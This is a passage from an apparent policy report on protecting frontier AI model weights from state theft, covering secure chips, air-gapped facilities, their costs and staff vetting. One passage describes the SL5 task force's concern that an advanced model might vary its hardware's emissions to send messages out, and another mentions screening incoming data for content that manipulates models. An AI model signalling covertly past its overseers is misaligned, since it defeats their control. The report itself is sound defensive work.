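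The closest existing devices are hardware security modules, which banks and others use to store encryption keys. They contain fairly simple chips, and researchers have spent decades working out which operations are safe to allow. A secure weight module would need something close to a full AI chip inside the same kind of casing. The US standard for tamper resistance, FIPS 140-3, doesn't explicitly cover attacks by states, so the module would also need a stricter specification.

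Leading firms estimate that tamper resistance against states will take 18 months to four years to develop. Work started now would finish between mid-2028 and the end of 2030, and engineers would still have to integrate the result with the new AI chip. A lab probably can't rely on the module to meet the SL5 Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029.

The proposed 10% limit on lost performance is a target, and nobody has measured a finished device. Gekker and colleagues expect the design of the AI chip to limit performance more than the security features do. That seems plausible, but it means a new and probably small project would have to design a chip nearly as fast as the best commercial ones. A module that ran at half their speed would be far too expensive for a whole fleet, though a lab might still accept it for one especially dangerous model.

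The hardest unsolved problem is deciding what the module should be allowed to output. Every answer reveals something about the model, and with enough answers an attacker can train a good imitation. The module could return only the most likely tokens, hide the model's reasoning, add noise or monitor for suspicious patterns of questions. All of these make the model less useful, and researchers don't yet know how to guarantee that the remaining leakage is harmless.

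Maintenance raises further problems. Engineers need to fix bugs in the module's firmware, but each update changes the fingerprint that other systems check for in its attestations. Whoever controls the keys that allow updates also becomes a target. Engineers would have to diagnose faults from limited error reports, since any tool that showed them the chip's memory could also show them the weights.

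Gekker and colleagues design the module mainly for running finished models, so a lab would still need another way to protect the weights during training and interpretability research. The module's narrow instruction set may also be a commercial risk, because the lab might have to wait for a new chip if the next generation of models needed a new kind of operation.

### What to switch on now

Confidential computing for finished models looks like good value on Blackwell chips if the lab adapts its software. A lab could start with the machines that run its most sensitive model. A 3% loss on 100 megawatts of capacity would cost about $25 million a year at Epoch AI's rate, and the lab would also have to pay engineers to build the key management and check the loading program. In return, a large group of people and programs could no longer read the weights.

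A lab may recover some of the cost through new business. Companies and governments with sensitive data increasingly want proof that an AI provider's staff can't read it, and the same protected areas can provide that proof. These areas also allow a lab to run its model on a customer's own servers without handing over readable weights, though a customer who can open the server would be a serious risk. A lab that wants this business may be able to justify confidential computing even without counting its protection against states.

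Removing stray copies and direct read access should still come first. A lab that rents servers from several cloud companies has more to gain from secure hardware than one that runs its best model in its own locked building, where fewer outsiders can reach the host software.

Labs should test the feature across many servers before committing to it for large training runs, to measure how much the blocked network shortcut reduces performance. A week-long trial on a few hundred chips would use little of a frontier lab's computing power. If the loss were 15%, a lab might accept it for the final stages of training, when the weights are most valuable, and leave early experiments unprotected.

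Closing the other gaps requires new chips. A lab can't make Blackwell independent of its host processor, change how existing processors encrypt their memory, or add tamper protection to a chip it has already bought. It can only ask for these features in future products, and it has to ask years before it needs them. Until then, the building and its guards have to provide the physical protection that the chips lack.

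## What does an isolated facility require, and what does it cost?

An isolated facility needs a network with no outside connections and a building that is hard to enter or eavesdrop on. Nobody seems to have published an itemised estimate for one that meets SL5. Prices for the secure rooms in which US contractors handle intelligence secrets suggest that construction would add roughly 1% to 9% to the capital cost of a large AI data centre. The real figure could well be higher, because most of those rooms are offices. Slower and less convenient work inside the facility may cost more than the building.

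### The building in the SL5 draft

The SL5 Task Force divides a lab's sites into Red Zones and Black Zones. Every computer with a network path to the protected models or secrets must be in a Red Zone, and so must every desk from which someone uses such a computer. A Black Zone can be in the same building but has no such path. Weight enclaves are inside Red Zones, and each must stay within a single facility.

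The construction rules come from ICD 705, the US intelligence community's directive on SCIFs (sensitive compartmented information facilities), which are rooms for handling intelligence secrets. The walls, floor and ceiling form one continuous barrier that also muffles sound. Windows are allowed only where safety codes require them, and pipes, cables and air ducts can't leave gaps. People enter through two interlocking doors, so nobody can slip in behind an authorised person. Guards have to respond to an alarm within 15 minutes if the secrets are locked in approved containers, or within five if they are not. Running servers can't be locked in a safe overnight, so the five-minute rule presumably applies, which in practice means keeping guards on site.

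The building also needs protection against leaked signals, which the US government calls TEMPEST. Shielding in the walls blocks radio signals, and separate power equipment stops an attacker from using changes in the electricity supply to learn about a computation. All equipment has to be wired, and the draft bans wireless devices, cameras and microphones.

Inside the weight enclaves, the server racks need their own shielded enclosures, which must weaken signals by 100 decibels, to a ten-billionth of their original power. A second reason the task force gives for this requirement is that an advanced AI model might deliberately vary its hardware's emissions to send messages out. The task force hasn't decided whether labs need the full 100 decibels.

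Labs may not need to follow every rule in ICD 705. The task force says which rules a lab needs depends on whether it is worried only about theft of weights and keys, or also about sabotage and theft of research ideas. Soundproofing, for example, does a lot to protect ideas that engineers discuss aloud but little to protect a terabyte file.

The rules recently became stricter. Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore (2025), in *Leasing SCIF Space*, a law firm's guide to the 2025 update of ICD 705, call the update the largest in 15 years. It makes radio shielding part of the basic structure, and they expect many existing SCIFs, if not most, to need a complete rebuild. The SL5 draft still cites the 2010 directive and a 2020 technical specification, though it says SL5 may need an updated version. A lab designing a building now should probably use the newer rules.

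Labs have few other standards to build from. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) finds that the most widely used security standards weren't designed for AI training. Outside classified settings, data centre standards also rarely require enough protection against leaked signals. NIST's July draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), analyses threats and gaps but offers only basic recommendations.

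The SL5 draft lets a lab's own chief security officer or site security manager certify the building. For a real SCIF, a government official does this after construction. The consulting firm Plante Moran's guide *Why classified space is now essential for federal contractors* (2026) puts the wait at six to 18 months, and Stolley and colleagues put it at 12 to 18. Self-certification saves the lab that time, but the certifying officer works for the company that needs the building to pass. The task force lists the value of self-certification as an open question.

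### How people cross an air gap

A lab can build an air gap fairly easily, but its staff then have to keep it intact for years. Data centres already use air gaps to protect the systems that run their cooling and power. According to Uptime Institute's *Real-time telemetry requires modern, flexible cybersecurity* (2026), operators often cross these gaps for reporting and maintenance, using USB devices, software interfaces or web portals. Staff at an SL5 site would have the same practical reasons to cross the gap.

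*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report by the policy institute IAPS that drew on 21 experts, warns that thieves could move weights out through the main network, covert channels, or the separate network that engineers use to manage servers. The Foundation for American Innovation singles out the management network because an attacker who takes it over can spread across a whole cluster. The management network therefore has to be behind the air gap too, so the lab's engineers can no longer fix a server from home.

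An isolated facility still has to bring in new data. The SL5 draft requires a physically separate staging area where software screens everything from outside, including training data, code, images and prompts, for content that could manipulate an AI model. People review whatever the software flags. The task force says today's best detection isn't good enough against sophisticated attackers, so screening would delay a lab's work without being fully reliable.

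These weaknesses help explain why the experts RAND consulted in 2024 thought a top state operation had a better than even chance of reaching into an air-gapped network. An air gap makes remote theft much harder, but the lab still needs the outbound cap and the rules on which code can run.

### RAND's inference-only design

In August 2026, RAND proposed a much more restricted facility, a secure inference data centre that only runs finished models. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts, connects them with data diodes, and uses formally verified protocols for the data passing between them.

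A data diode is a device that physically lets data flow in only one direction. In a common design, a light source at one end of an optical fibre faces a sensor at the other end, so no signal can travel back. Unlike a firewall, the diode has no software rule that an attacker could change. Ordinary network software doesn't work across a diode because it waits for the receiver to confirm each message. Engineers have to write simpler protocols that repeat messages or add error-correcting data. These protocols are also easier to verify.

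A service that answers questions needs a path in and a path out, so it needs at least two diodes. An attacker could still hide a command in a question and collect stolen data from the answer, so the service also needs an outbound cap. The diodes prevent commands from entering on the outgoing path and weights from leaving on the incoming path.

In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer, who works at RAND, and Young (2026) describe a similar facility and how they designed it. They began with the losses they wanted to prevent, listed the steps needed to run a model, and removed every step and feature they could. The first two columns of the table below give their decisions, and the third gives a likely consequence of each.

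| Question | Decision | Likely consequence |
|---|---|---|
| When does the service run? | Intermittently, with delays allowed | Unsuitable for live chat |
| What software and connections does it have? | Fixed software, no networking | No quick experiments or updates |
| How do engineers design it? | Custom-built for one purpose | Little reuse of ordinary data centre designs |
| What can people bring in? | Restricted physical inputs | Repairs have to wait for approved parts |
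| Who works on site? | As few people as possible | Fewer potential insiders, slower repairs |

Comer and Young conclude that adding security controls to a general-purpose data centre has "limited upside". This seems right for a site that only has to answer questions, since most of what makes an ordinary data centre flexible is also useful to an attacker. Their conclusion doesn't help a lab whose researchers need that flexibility.

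RAND says labs and governments can build these centres today with proven technology. In 2024, however, it concluded that nobody could yet reach SL5, and in 2025 Nevo wrote that no existing facility or plan could both defend a frontier model against top states and make full use of it. The new design does not allow full use, because it excludes training, limits connections and keeps software fixed. It is meant for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. RAND also recommends starting detailed design and prototyping, so "today" means that work can begin without new inventions.

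### What construction adds to the bill

Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would require "tens of billions" in funding. Ordinary AI data centres also cost that much, so the estimate is little help in working out the price of security. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts a typical data centre at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion goes to computing hardware and $14 billion to everything else.

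A rough estimate of the added cost can start from Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* (2026) estimates that the operating part cost $14.0 billion and has 369 megawatts of computing power. Microsoft's *Inside the world’s most powerful AI datacenter* gives the floor area as 1.2 million square feet across three buildings. Only the first building was operating when Epoch AI made its estimate, so the cost probably covers about a third of that area.

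Plante Moran says large SCIFs cost around $500 per square foot, and small or complex ones often cost more than $1,000. Bisnow's *Shielding Secrets While Adding Lounges*, a property news article, also says costs frequently exceed $500.

The US Army Corps of Engineers' *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) Costing Guidance* (2012) is older but more detailed. It estimates the extra cost of a SCIF over ordinary office space by multiplying the office cost by factors for size, threat, shielding and labour. For a large, shielded SCIF in the United States with the highest threat rating, the extra cost is 1.4 times the office cost for construction, plus 1.3 times for security staff who watch the builders. At the guidance's example office cost of $252 per square foot, that adds about $680 per square foot.

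| Secure construction per square foot | Cost for 1.2 million sq ft | Share of $14.0 billion | Share if the first building has a third of the area |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 (large SCIF) | $0.6 billion | 4.3% | 1.4% |
| $680 (Army formula, 2012 prices) | $0.8 billion | 5.8% | 1.9% |
| $1,000 (small or complex SCIF) | $1.2 billion | 8.6% | 2.9% |

The shares are low because an AI data centre is already very expensive per square foot. If Fairwater has the typical split between hardware and everything else, its buildings, power and cooling cost $3,700 per square foot, even when averaged over all 1.2 million square feet. The $500 and $1,000 prices also overstate the extra cost in one respect, because they cover the whole room, including walls that a data centre would need anyway.

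Other differences have the opposite effect, and they may be larger. An office SCIF has a few cables and air ducts to protect, while Fairwater has 72.6 miles of mechanical piping and 120 miles of medium-voltage underground cable. Everything that enters a Red Zone has to pass through the barrier without leaving a gap. Conditioning power for hundreds of megawatts of chips is also very different from conditioning it for a few hundred desks.

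The shielded racks are an extra cost. If each rack draws about 125 kilowatts, a 369-megawatt site has roughly 3,000 of them. At a hypothetical $100,000 per rack, shielding would add $300 million, or about 2% of the capital cost. Shielding can also interfere with cooling and repairs, so a lab should test a few racks before ordering thousands.

Even if security doubled the cost of everything except the computing hardware, a typical site would cost about a third more. This upper limit is easier to defend than a precise figure. A lab deciding whether to build this way could plan for a 10% increase and ask its engineers what might raise it towards 30%.

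### Why adding it later costs more

IAPS says that building security features in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding them later, and sometimes the only way to get them. There seems to be no published figure for how much this saves at an AI data centre. For SCIFs, Stolley and colleagues warn that a retrofit may cost more than a complete rebuild, because the shielding has to go into the walls. They add that nobody can use the space during the work.

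Retrofitting a data centre is so expensive because the space has to close. At Epoch AI's rate of $8.5 million per megawatt per year, 369 megawatts cost about $3.1 billion a year to own and run. Closing the site for six months would waste nearly $1.6 billion, or slightly less if the idle chips use no electricity. That is more than the highest construction figure in the table, and it doesn't include any shielding. A lab could close one hall at a time, but builders would then be working next to running servers that hold its weights.

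Secure construction can also cause delays. Plante Moran says that everyone who works on a SCIF must be a US citizen and that some roles require clearances, which reduces the choice of contractors. Stolley and colleagues expect delays for vault doors and special seals. The Carnegie Endowment estimates that opening a year late costs more than $5 million per megawatt. At this size, that comes to over $1.8 billion, so a four-month delay would cost about $600 million, as much as the secure construction itself at $500 per square foot.

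The SL5 draft's plan of building early and switching to the higher security level later avoids most of this cost. If the site has the walls, shielding and doors from the start, the lab can earn money from it at a lower security level while finishing the equipment and staff procedures. The lab still has to supervise the original builders, because someone who works on the walls can hide a listening device in them.

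### Working behind the gap

A researcher in a Red Zone can't search the web, download a new software library or join a video call. A visiting technician needs an escort. If a tool breaks, the repair has to go through the staging area. Each delay may be short, but AI research consists of many small attempts, so the delays add up.

Nobody has published a measurement of the total slowdown, and Anthropic hasn't yet reported results from its trials. As a rough estimate, if isolation made the research done on 369 megawatts 10% less productive, it would waste about $310 million worth of computing a year. Within four years, the loss would exceed the $1.2 billion construction figure. This estimate leaves out salaries and the harm from falling behind a competitor, which a lab might fear most.

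Isolation may hinder automated research less than human research. AI agents inside the network don't need phones or video calls, and they can work through the night on data the lab has already brought in. They would still need new data and software from outside, and people would still have to check their results.

An SL5 network also can't serve customers over the internet, because the draft prohibits all external connections. The lab could sell access to a less capable model that runs elsewhere. If it served the protected model from an ordinary data centre, thieves would target that data centre instead, and the SL5 facility would protect very little.

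The cost of isolating a model depends on where its value comes from. The SL5 Task Force expects frontier models' value to come increasingly from research inside the lab and less from serving customers. If that's right, a lab loses little by keeping its strongest model off the market for a while. But for a lab that relies on revenue from its best current model to pay for its next data centre, SL5 would cost far more than the construction figures.

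Isolation also restricts training to a single site. Microsoft is building a network to train models across data centres in different regions as if they were one supercomputer. Under the SL5 draft, weight enclaves could exchange the large volumes of data this requires only on encrypted disks. A courier who delivers 1,000 terabytes in six hours matches a connection of about 370 gigabits per second, but the data still takes six hours to arrive, and chips in an ordinary training run may exchange updates every few seconds.

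The draft doesn't make clear whether a campus counts as a single facility, which may matter more for training than any other open question about the building. Epoch AI projects that by the second quarter of 2028 Fairwater will have 11 buildings and about ten times the computing power of its first building. A lab could use all of that power for one training run only if an enclave can cover the whole campus. The draft requires hardened, alarmed conduit for enclave traffic that leaves a Red Zone, including encrypted traffic between buildings. That might make a campus-wide enclave acceptable, but the task force still has to decide how physically separate enclaves must be.

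### Can the links between sites be trusted?

The SL5 network can cover several sites, such as a data centre in the countryside and an office in San Francisco. The cables between them cross land that the lab doesn't control, so the air gap is only as secure as the encryption on those cables.

The draft follows a US National Security Agency rule by requiring two encryptors in series on each link, from different manufacturers. If each device independently had a 10% chance of containing a flaw that the attacker could use, the attacker would have only a 1% chance of getting through both. The second device is probably good value, since it costs very little compared with a data centre. But it causes more outages, because each encryptor has to block all traffic when it fails. The task force hasn't settled how labs should provide backups.

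If encryption devices from two manufacturers use the same algorithm, a mathematical advance could weaken both with little warning. The draft doesn't explicitly require different algorithms, but a lab could ask for them, and for devices that let it replace an algorithm quickly. The lab could also send secret keys between its sites by courier, so that the devices don't have to agree on keys over the cable. Older methods of agreeing on keys are the part of encryption most vulnerable to a future quantum computer.

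A state can also record encrypted traffic on the links now and decrypt it years later. Under the draft, large transfers of weights never use the links, so a recording would contain mainly code, experimental results and the models' answers. The links therefore put a lab's ideas at greater risk than its weights.

This helps explain why the task force allows links between offices and data centres but not directly between weight enclaves. The outbound cap limits traffic leaving an enclave for the wider network. A link between enclaves fast enough for training would have no such limit, so an attacker who broke its encryption could copy the whole model quickly. Disks also depend on encryption, but a thief first has to get hold of one, while someone who taps a cable may copy everything unnoticed.

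The SL5 Task Force leaves open whether any long-distance connection can withstand a top state, even with several encryptors. If one can, labs might be able to train across sites. Otherwise, the link to the San Francisco office is also in doubt, and researchers might have to move to wherever the data centre is. Many would refuse, and a lab might consider losing a tenth of its best people worse than the entire construction bill.

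### A pilot or a full site first?

Nevo recommends that the US government start with small pilot facilities that run models but don't train them from scratch. The government would use them to test security technology, train staff and find design problems before anyone builds at full scale. It could also use them for sensitive work, and for emergency protection of models that turn out to need it after training. RAND's design would suit such a pilot well.

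The table compares a 10-megawatt pilot site with a one-gigawatt training site. It uses Epoch AI's figure of $44 billion per gigawatt, a floor area of 3,250 square feet per megawatt (Fairwater's whole floor area divided by the power of its first building), and $1,000 per square foot for secure construction. The $200 million for custom design, verification and testing is an invented figure and is the same for both sites.

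| | Inference pilot | Full training site |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data centre | $440 million | $44 billion |
| Secure construction | $33 million | $3.3 billion |
| Design, verification and testing | $200 million | $200 million |
| Total | About $670 million | About $47.5 billion |
| Extra cost of security | 53% | 8% |

The pilot puts far less money at risk, although it looks inefficient as a percentage. If shielded racks overheat or the staging area delays all the work, the lab learns this on a project that costs about a seventieth as much as the full site. Much of the design work would also carry over if the full site keeps the same basic structure. It may not, because the fixed software and minimal staff in RAND's design don't suit training.

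A pilot could be even smaller. Microsoft says that one of its racks has 14 terabytes of pooled memory, enough for a 1-terabyte model, and can produce 865,000 tokens per second. At that speed, a single rack would reach the earlier example's outbound cap of a billion tokens a day in about 20 minutes. A frontier model would presumably run more slowly, but the cap would still limit a small pilot long before its computing power did, unless most of the output stayed inside for AI agents to use.

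The pilot's main weakness is that it protects only the copy it holds. The lab has to train the model somewhere else, and a thief can steal it there before the lab moves it, or from any other site where the lab keeps serving it. Moving a newly dangerous model into an emergency shelter helps only if nobody has stolen it yet and the lab destroys the other copies. The pilot is immediately useful to a government that wants to run a model on secret data, while a lab benefits mostly from what the staff learn and from being ready sooner.

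A full training site protects the weights from the beginning, but buying one first would risk a lot of money on an untested design. The accelerators that SL5 requires don't exist yet, the rules on links and enclaves may change, and nobody knows how much the site would slow research. Unless a government has decided that it needs secure training whatever the price, the pilot is the better first purchase. Nevo would have the government own the full-scale facilities and companies help to run them. That arrangement depends partly on who should pay.

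Waiting for the pilot's results before planning anything larger would also be a mistake. At the sites Epoch AI tracks, reaching one gigawatt takes 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction. At Fairwater, builders were levelling the ground in May 2026 for buildings that should open in 2028, the first year in which the task force wants SL5 to be possible. A lab that wants the option of using such buildings has to include the continuous walls, shielding space and separate power equipment in the drawings before construction starts.

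## Can private companies vet and monitor their own staff well enough?

A private company can probably catch many careless or greedy employees, but it can't count on catching someone a top state has planted or recruited. Governments can search records that companies can't see, and they can prosecute people who lie to them. A lab can partly make up for lacking these powers by giving very few people access to the weights, which also keeps the group small enough to check thoroughly.

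### How an attacker gets inside help

Insider threats matter from SL3 up, and they matter more at each higher level, because better technical defences make recruiting an employee easier relative to attacking the lab's systems. An attacker who can't cross an air gap, for example, can still try to bribe someone who works behind it.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo* describes a case in which prosecutors charged two Twitter employees with giving Saudi officials private information about users, including critics of the Saudi government. In 2022, a jury convicted one of them, who had received payments from a Saudi official. Both already worked at Twitter when they passed on the information, so a check at hiring might well have found nothing.

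Extortion is even harder to screen for, because an employee with a clean record may be coerced through threats to a relative in a hostile country. Nevo recommends clear procedures for lab employees to contact the government when they receive threats, and suggests that a few key people may eventually need special protection. Such procedures cost little, but they work only if employees trust that they won't lose their jobs for reporting a threat.

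Attackers can also get their own people hired. Gekker and colleagues describe North Korean operatives who won remote IT jobs in the United States with stolen identities and AI-generated photos. Some used "laptop farms", where an accomplice keeps the employer's laptops running at an American address. Meeting new employees in person and checking their documents should stop most of these schemes cheaply, but it won't stop a state that sends an engineer with real qualifications. RAND's experts thought a top state operation would very probably get an agent hired at an average technology company.

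A hacker using a stolen employee account appears in the lab's systems as that employee. Monitoring and two-person approval help against this, but vetting the employee doesn't. A lab that can afford only one personnel measure may therefore get more from monitoring, which works against both dishonest employees and hijacked accounts.

### The five sensitivity levels

The SL5 Task Force's draft assigns every job a sensitivity level based on its access to protected models and critical security systems. The levels run from SenL-1, for ordinary corporate jobs, to SenL-5, for custodians of the weights. Everyone fills in a "Private SF-86", a long disclosure form modelled on the one for US government clearance applicants.

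| Level | Vetting | Monitoring | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Disclosure form, checked against sources a company can lawfully use | Periodic criminal checks and account audits | Confidentiality agreement, acknowledgement of monitoring |
| SenL-3 | The same | More intensive | Also report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Also verified interviews with the employee and referees | More intensive again | Also report travel and accept two-person approval |
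| SenL-5 | The same as SenL-4 | Intensive monitoring of everything done on the restricted systems | Also follow custodian rules and accept restrictions after leaving |

The lab repeats the screening every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5. It also rescreens people when they move to a more sensitive job or when monitoring turns up a warning sign. Security, legal and human resources staff handle the warnings together and can suspend a person's access. Human resources matters because some insiders quarrel with colleagues or become visibly resentful before they do any harm.

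Some of the restrictions after employment may be unenforceable in California, where most frontier labs have their headquarters. The state doesn't enforce most agreements not to join a competitor, so a lab probably can't keep former custodians from working for a rival, though it can still hold them to secrecy.

Anyone without SenL-5 clearance, including vendors and SenL-4 staff, needs a SenL-5 escort throughout a visit to a Red Zone (the protected part of a site), and the lab logs what they do. Two authorised people must be in the zone at all times. These rules make it hard to plug in a copying device unseen, but they also give a spy a reason to recruit two people who often share a shift, so a lab should vary the pairs.

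Everyone in a Red Zone needs SenL-5 clearance or an escort, which conflicts with the aim of having few custodians. Researchers' desks are in Red Zones too, so the rule applies even to researchers who only send questions to the model. With 1,000 such researchers, the lab would have to put all of them through its strictest vetting or, at one escort for every five people, find 200 escorts. The task force should probably add separate clearances for entering the building and for handling the weights, which would avoid this problem.

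### What a government can check

The task force calls its scheme the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearance, but says it is still an open question whether any private vetting is enough for SL5. Gekker and colleagues describe what government investigations add to ordinary commercial checks. In the table, the draft's private vetting falls between the two.

| | Commercial check | SL5 draft's private vetting | Government clearance |
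|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal record and past jobs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Money problems, foreign contacts and travel | Rarely | What the applicant discloses and lawful private sources show | Yes, with legal authority to dig deeper |
| Links to foreign intelligence services | No | Only if they appear in private sources | Yes, using government intelligence |
| Polygraph test | No | No | Sometimes |
| Penalty for lying | Loss of the job | Loss of the job | Possible prosecution |

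The row on foreign intelligence matters most for SL5. A planted agent will have a clean criminal record and good references. An intelligence agency may know that one of the applicant's contacts works for a foreign service, but a background-check company almost certainly doesn't.

US law bars most private employers from using polygraphs, but this is a smaller disadvantage than it seems because polygraphs can miss spies. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow, passed two while he was spying. His case also shows that cleared employees with decades of service can be spies.

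Investigators typically charge thousands of dollars for a top-level clearance, which is little compared with an AI researcher's salary. The delay is a bigger problem, because these clearances commonly take many months. The process starts only after a conditional job offer, according to the US government's *PV Basics Fact Sheet*. LawAI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) concludes that existing hiring and clearance procedures are too slow to bring outside AI experts into government during a national security crisis. A lab that suddenly decided to protect a model at SL5 would face similar delays in clearing the experts it already employs.

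A lab also can't get clearances for its staff on its own. It needs a government sponsor and approval for the company itself, which companies normally get when they take on classified work. Gekker and colleagues suggest that the government could instead run selected checks, such as one for links to foreign intelligence, without issuing a clearance. That seems a better fit for a lab that needs to know whether it can trust 20 people with weights but doesn't need access to government secrets.

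### Where the law gets in the way

California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act applies when an employer pays an outside firm to investigate someone's background. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* explains that the employer must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written permission and let the person request a copy of the report. These rules protect ordinary applicants from secret and possibly false accusations, but a spy could also use them to read what the investigators found. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a US Senate committee that the law can keep companies from checking for foreign influence at all.

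The SL5 Task Force is also unsure how much of its monitoring is feasible in California or in Illinois, which has a strict law on biometric data such as fingerprints. It hasn't settled what would count as equivalent screening for people who aren't US citizens or who work in offices abroad.

In June 2026, a presidential memorandum directed the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to form security partnerships with willing AI companies, which could include help with vetting staff. Just Security suggests that the government could keep sensitive findings to itself and send the lab only a recommendation about access, and that Congress could override the state procedures for a small set of sensitive jobs.

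This would avoid warning a spy, but it would leave an honest employee unable to answer an accusation that nobody will explain. A lab could reduce the harm by moving the person to other work at the same pay. An independent appeal would be better, though it would take longer to set up.

The nuclear industry shows that the law can give private companies stronger powers to vet and monitor staff. Nevo cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a precedent for changing employment law to allow more screening. The commission's rules require private power companies to investigate anyone with unescorted access to the protected parts of a plant, including an FBI fingerprint check and a psychological assessment. Supervisors and colleagues must also watch for worrying changes in behaviour. The company decides who gets access, but it can draw on government records and has clear legal backing.

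RAND studied seven US security regimes, including the nuclear industry's, for lessons on frontier AI. The comparison has limits. AI labs don't need a licence to operate, as nuclear power plants do, so no regulator can currently impose the same duties on every lab. Reactor staff also mostly follow fixed procedures, which makes unusual behaviour easier to notice than it is in research.

### Two criminal cases and what gave the suspects away

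In 2026, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI trade secrets. The stolen material ran to thousands of pages and included designs for custom hardware and software for training models, according to Gekker and colleagues. The 2024 indictment accused him of secretly working for two Chinese technology companies at the time, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. The department also said he had moved the files from Google's network to his personal account.

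An outbound cap wouldn't have stopped files that small. Blocking uploads to personal accounts would have closed this route for very little money. The draft's limits on second jobs would have made his outside work a clear breach, but such a rule depends on the employee's honesty unless someone checks. If he began the outside work after Google hired him, no check at hiring could have found it.

In the second case, which remains unproven, the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer in October 2026 for allegedly hiding a recording device in a conference room. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the device on 30 September in a USB port behind a television. The company says its own AI models helped it work out who had planted the device. It has no indication that the engineer improperly accessed or took model weights, source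 code or customer data.

The engineer has pleaded not guilty to a single charge of intercepting conversations, which carries up to five years in prison, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026). Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) reports that prosecutors opposed his release and pointed to his frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family. In November the judge granted him bail, citing insufficient evidence that he was spying for the Saudi government, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*.

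If the allegations are true, there were warning signs before anyone found the device. Cameras recorded the engineer near the room about six times in September, though he wasn't authorized to use it. He also repeatedly used a work tool to ask about buildings, meeting rooms and calendars. The room had no camera until OpenAI added one, which recorded him checking behind the television, according to the FBI.

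Those signs are much easier to interpret afterwards. Suppose a monitoring system flags 1% of honest employees each year, and one person in a company of 5,000 is a spy. Even if the system flags the spy, investigators also have to look into about 50 innocent people. Among 20 custodians, the same system would raise a false alarm about once every five years, so the lab could make it far more sensitive and still have a manageable number of false alarms.

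Regular rescreening might not have helped either. The engineer joined OpenAI in July 2025, about 14 months before the device appeared. Under the SL5 draft, a SenL-5 employee would have been screened a second time by then, but a SenL-1 employee would not have been due for another four months. A lab that mostly fears recruitment after hiring should put more effort into continuous monitoring than into rescreening.

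### The price in talent, trust and time

A lab could lose many of its best researchers if it vetted staff strictly. US government clearance normally requires citizenship, and Just Security cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. Many of them are now US citizens, so a citizenship rule would exclude fewer than 70%, but it would still harm labs.

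Labs can screen staff for foreign ties instead of treating nationality as a measure of risk. US arms-export rules allow some transfers to foreign employees if the company screens them for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel or business ties. Just Security recommends adapting this to AI labs, with deeper checks for people who could do more harm. This seems fairer and more useful than a ban on foreigners, which would not have stopped Aldrich Ames, an American CIA officer who spied for the Soviet Union.

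Some restrictions by nationality are outside a lab's control. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person could use two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees' access to them. The department lifted the rule on 30 June, but a lab that relies on foreign custodians has to plan for another one, at least by having enough other trained people to keep its systems running.

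The loss of trust is harder to measure. Government investigators look at mental health treatment, drug use and personal finances, and a lab that asked about the same things might drive away people who would pass the vetting. Employees might also avoid treatment, or hide the fact that a stranger had approached them suspiciously, for fear of losing their access. That would make the lab less secure, because staff reports of odd behavior are one of its best ways to find a spy.

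The amount of work a lab loses to vetting delays depends mainly on how many people it vets. If 1,000 researchers each waited six months and did no useful work meanwhile, the lab would lose 500 person-years, compared with 10 for 20 custodians. In practice, people can work on less sensitive projects while they wait, and the SL5 draft allows provisional access with extra safeguards.

### Fewer people first, then deeper checks

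A lab should cut the number of people with access before it pays for deeper vetting. The table uses the invented 0.1% yearly risk per person from the earlier access example, and the assumption that better vetting halves that risk.

| | Ordinary vetting | Vetting that halves the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people with access | 63% | 39% |
| 100 people with access | 9.5% | 4.9% |

Vetting alone would have to remove nine-tenths of the risk from every person to get from 63% to 9.5%, and that seems very optimistic. Cutting access also makes the vetting ten times cheaper, since there are only 100 people to check. The US government also limits how many people can see its secrets, and some people who have passed the vetting get no access until their work requires it.

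But the table treats each person's risk as fixed, although a state chooses whom to approach. If only 20 people can reach the weights, an intelligence service can study each of them for years. Suppose this attention raises each person's annual risk from 0.1% to 2%. The chance that at least one of the 20 gives in would then rise from 2% to 33% a year. Two-person approval would reduce the danger, but the service could go after the second person too.

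That is the best reason to vet the remaining few as deeply as the law allows. A lab also can't remove everyone's access, because somebody has to maintain the servers, manage the keys and write the access rules. Those people could help a thief even if they never open the weights, so they belong in the top tier too.

A lab can afford even expensive measures for 20 to 100 people. It could pay for thorough interviews, a security officer whom custodians know and trust, and financial help for anyone who gets into debt. It could also ask the government to check just those names against its intelligence. Government background checks ranked tenth for cost-effectiveness in the July 2026 expert survey, and they would probably be more cost-effective if labs requested them only for this small group.

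## How secure are the leading labs now, and how would anyone know?

The most secure AI labs are probably between SL2 and SL3 on RAND's scale of security levels, with a few measures from higher levels, and none is known to claim that it can stop an attack by one of the most capable states. This estimate is rough because labs keep the details of their defences secret and no outside body seems to publish assessments of labs against RAND's levels. The public evidence consists of the labs' own frameworks, a few outside judgements and known incidents. A lab can learn much more about its own security by paying people to attack it.

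### What the labs have promised

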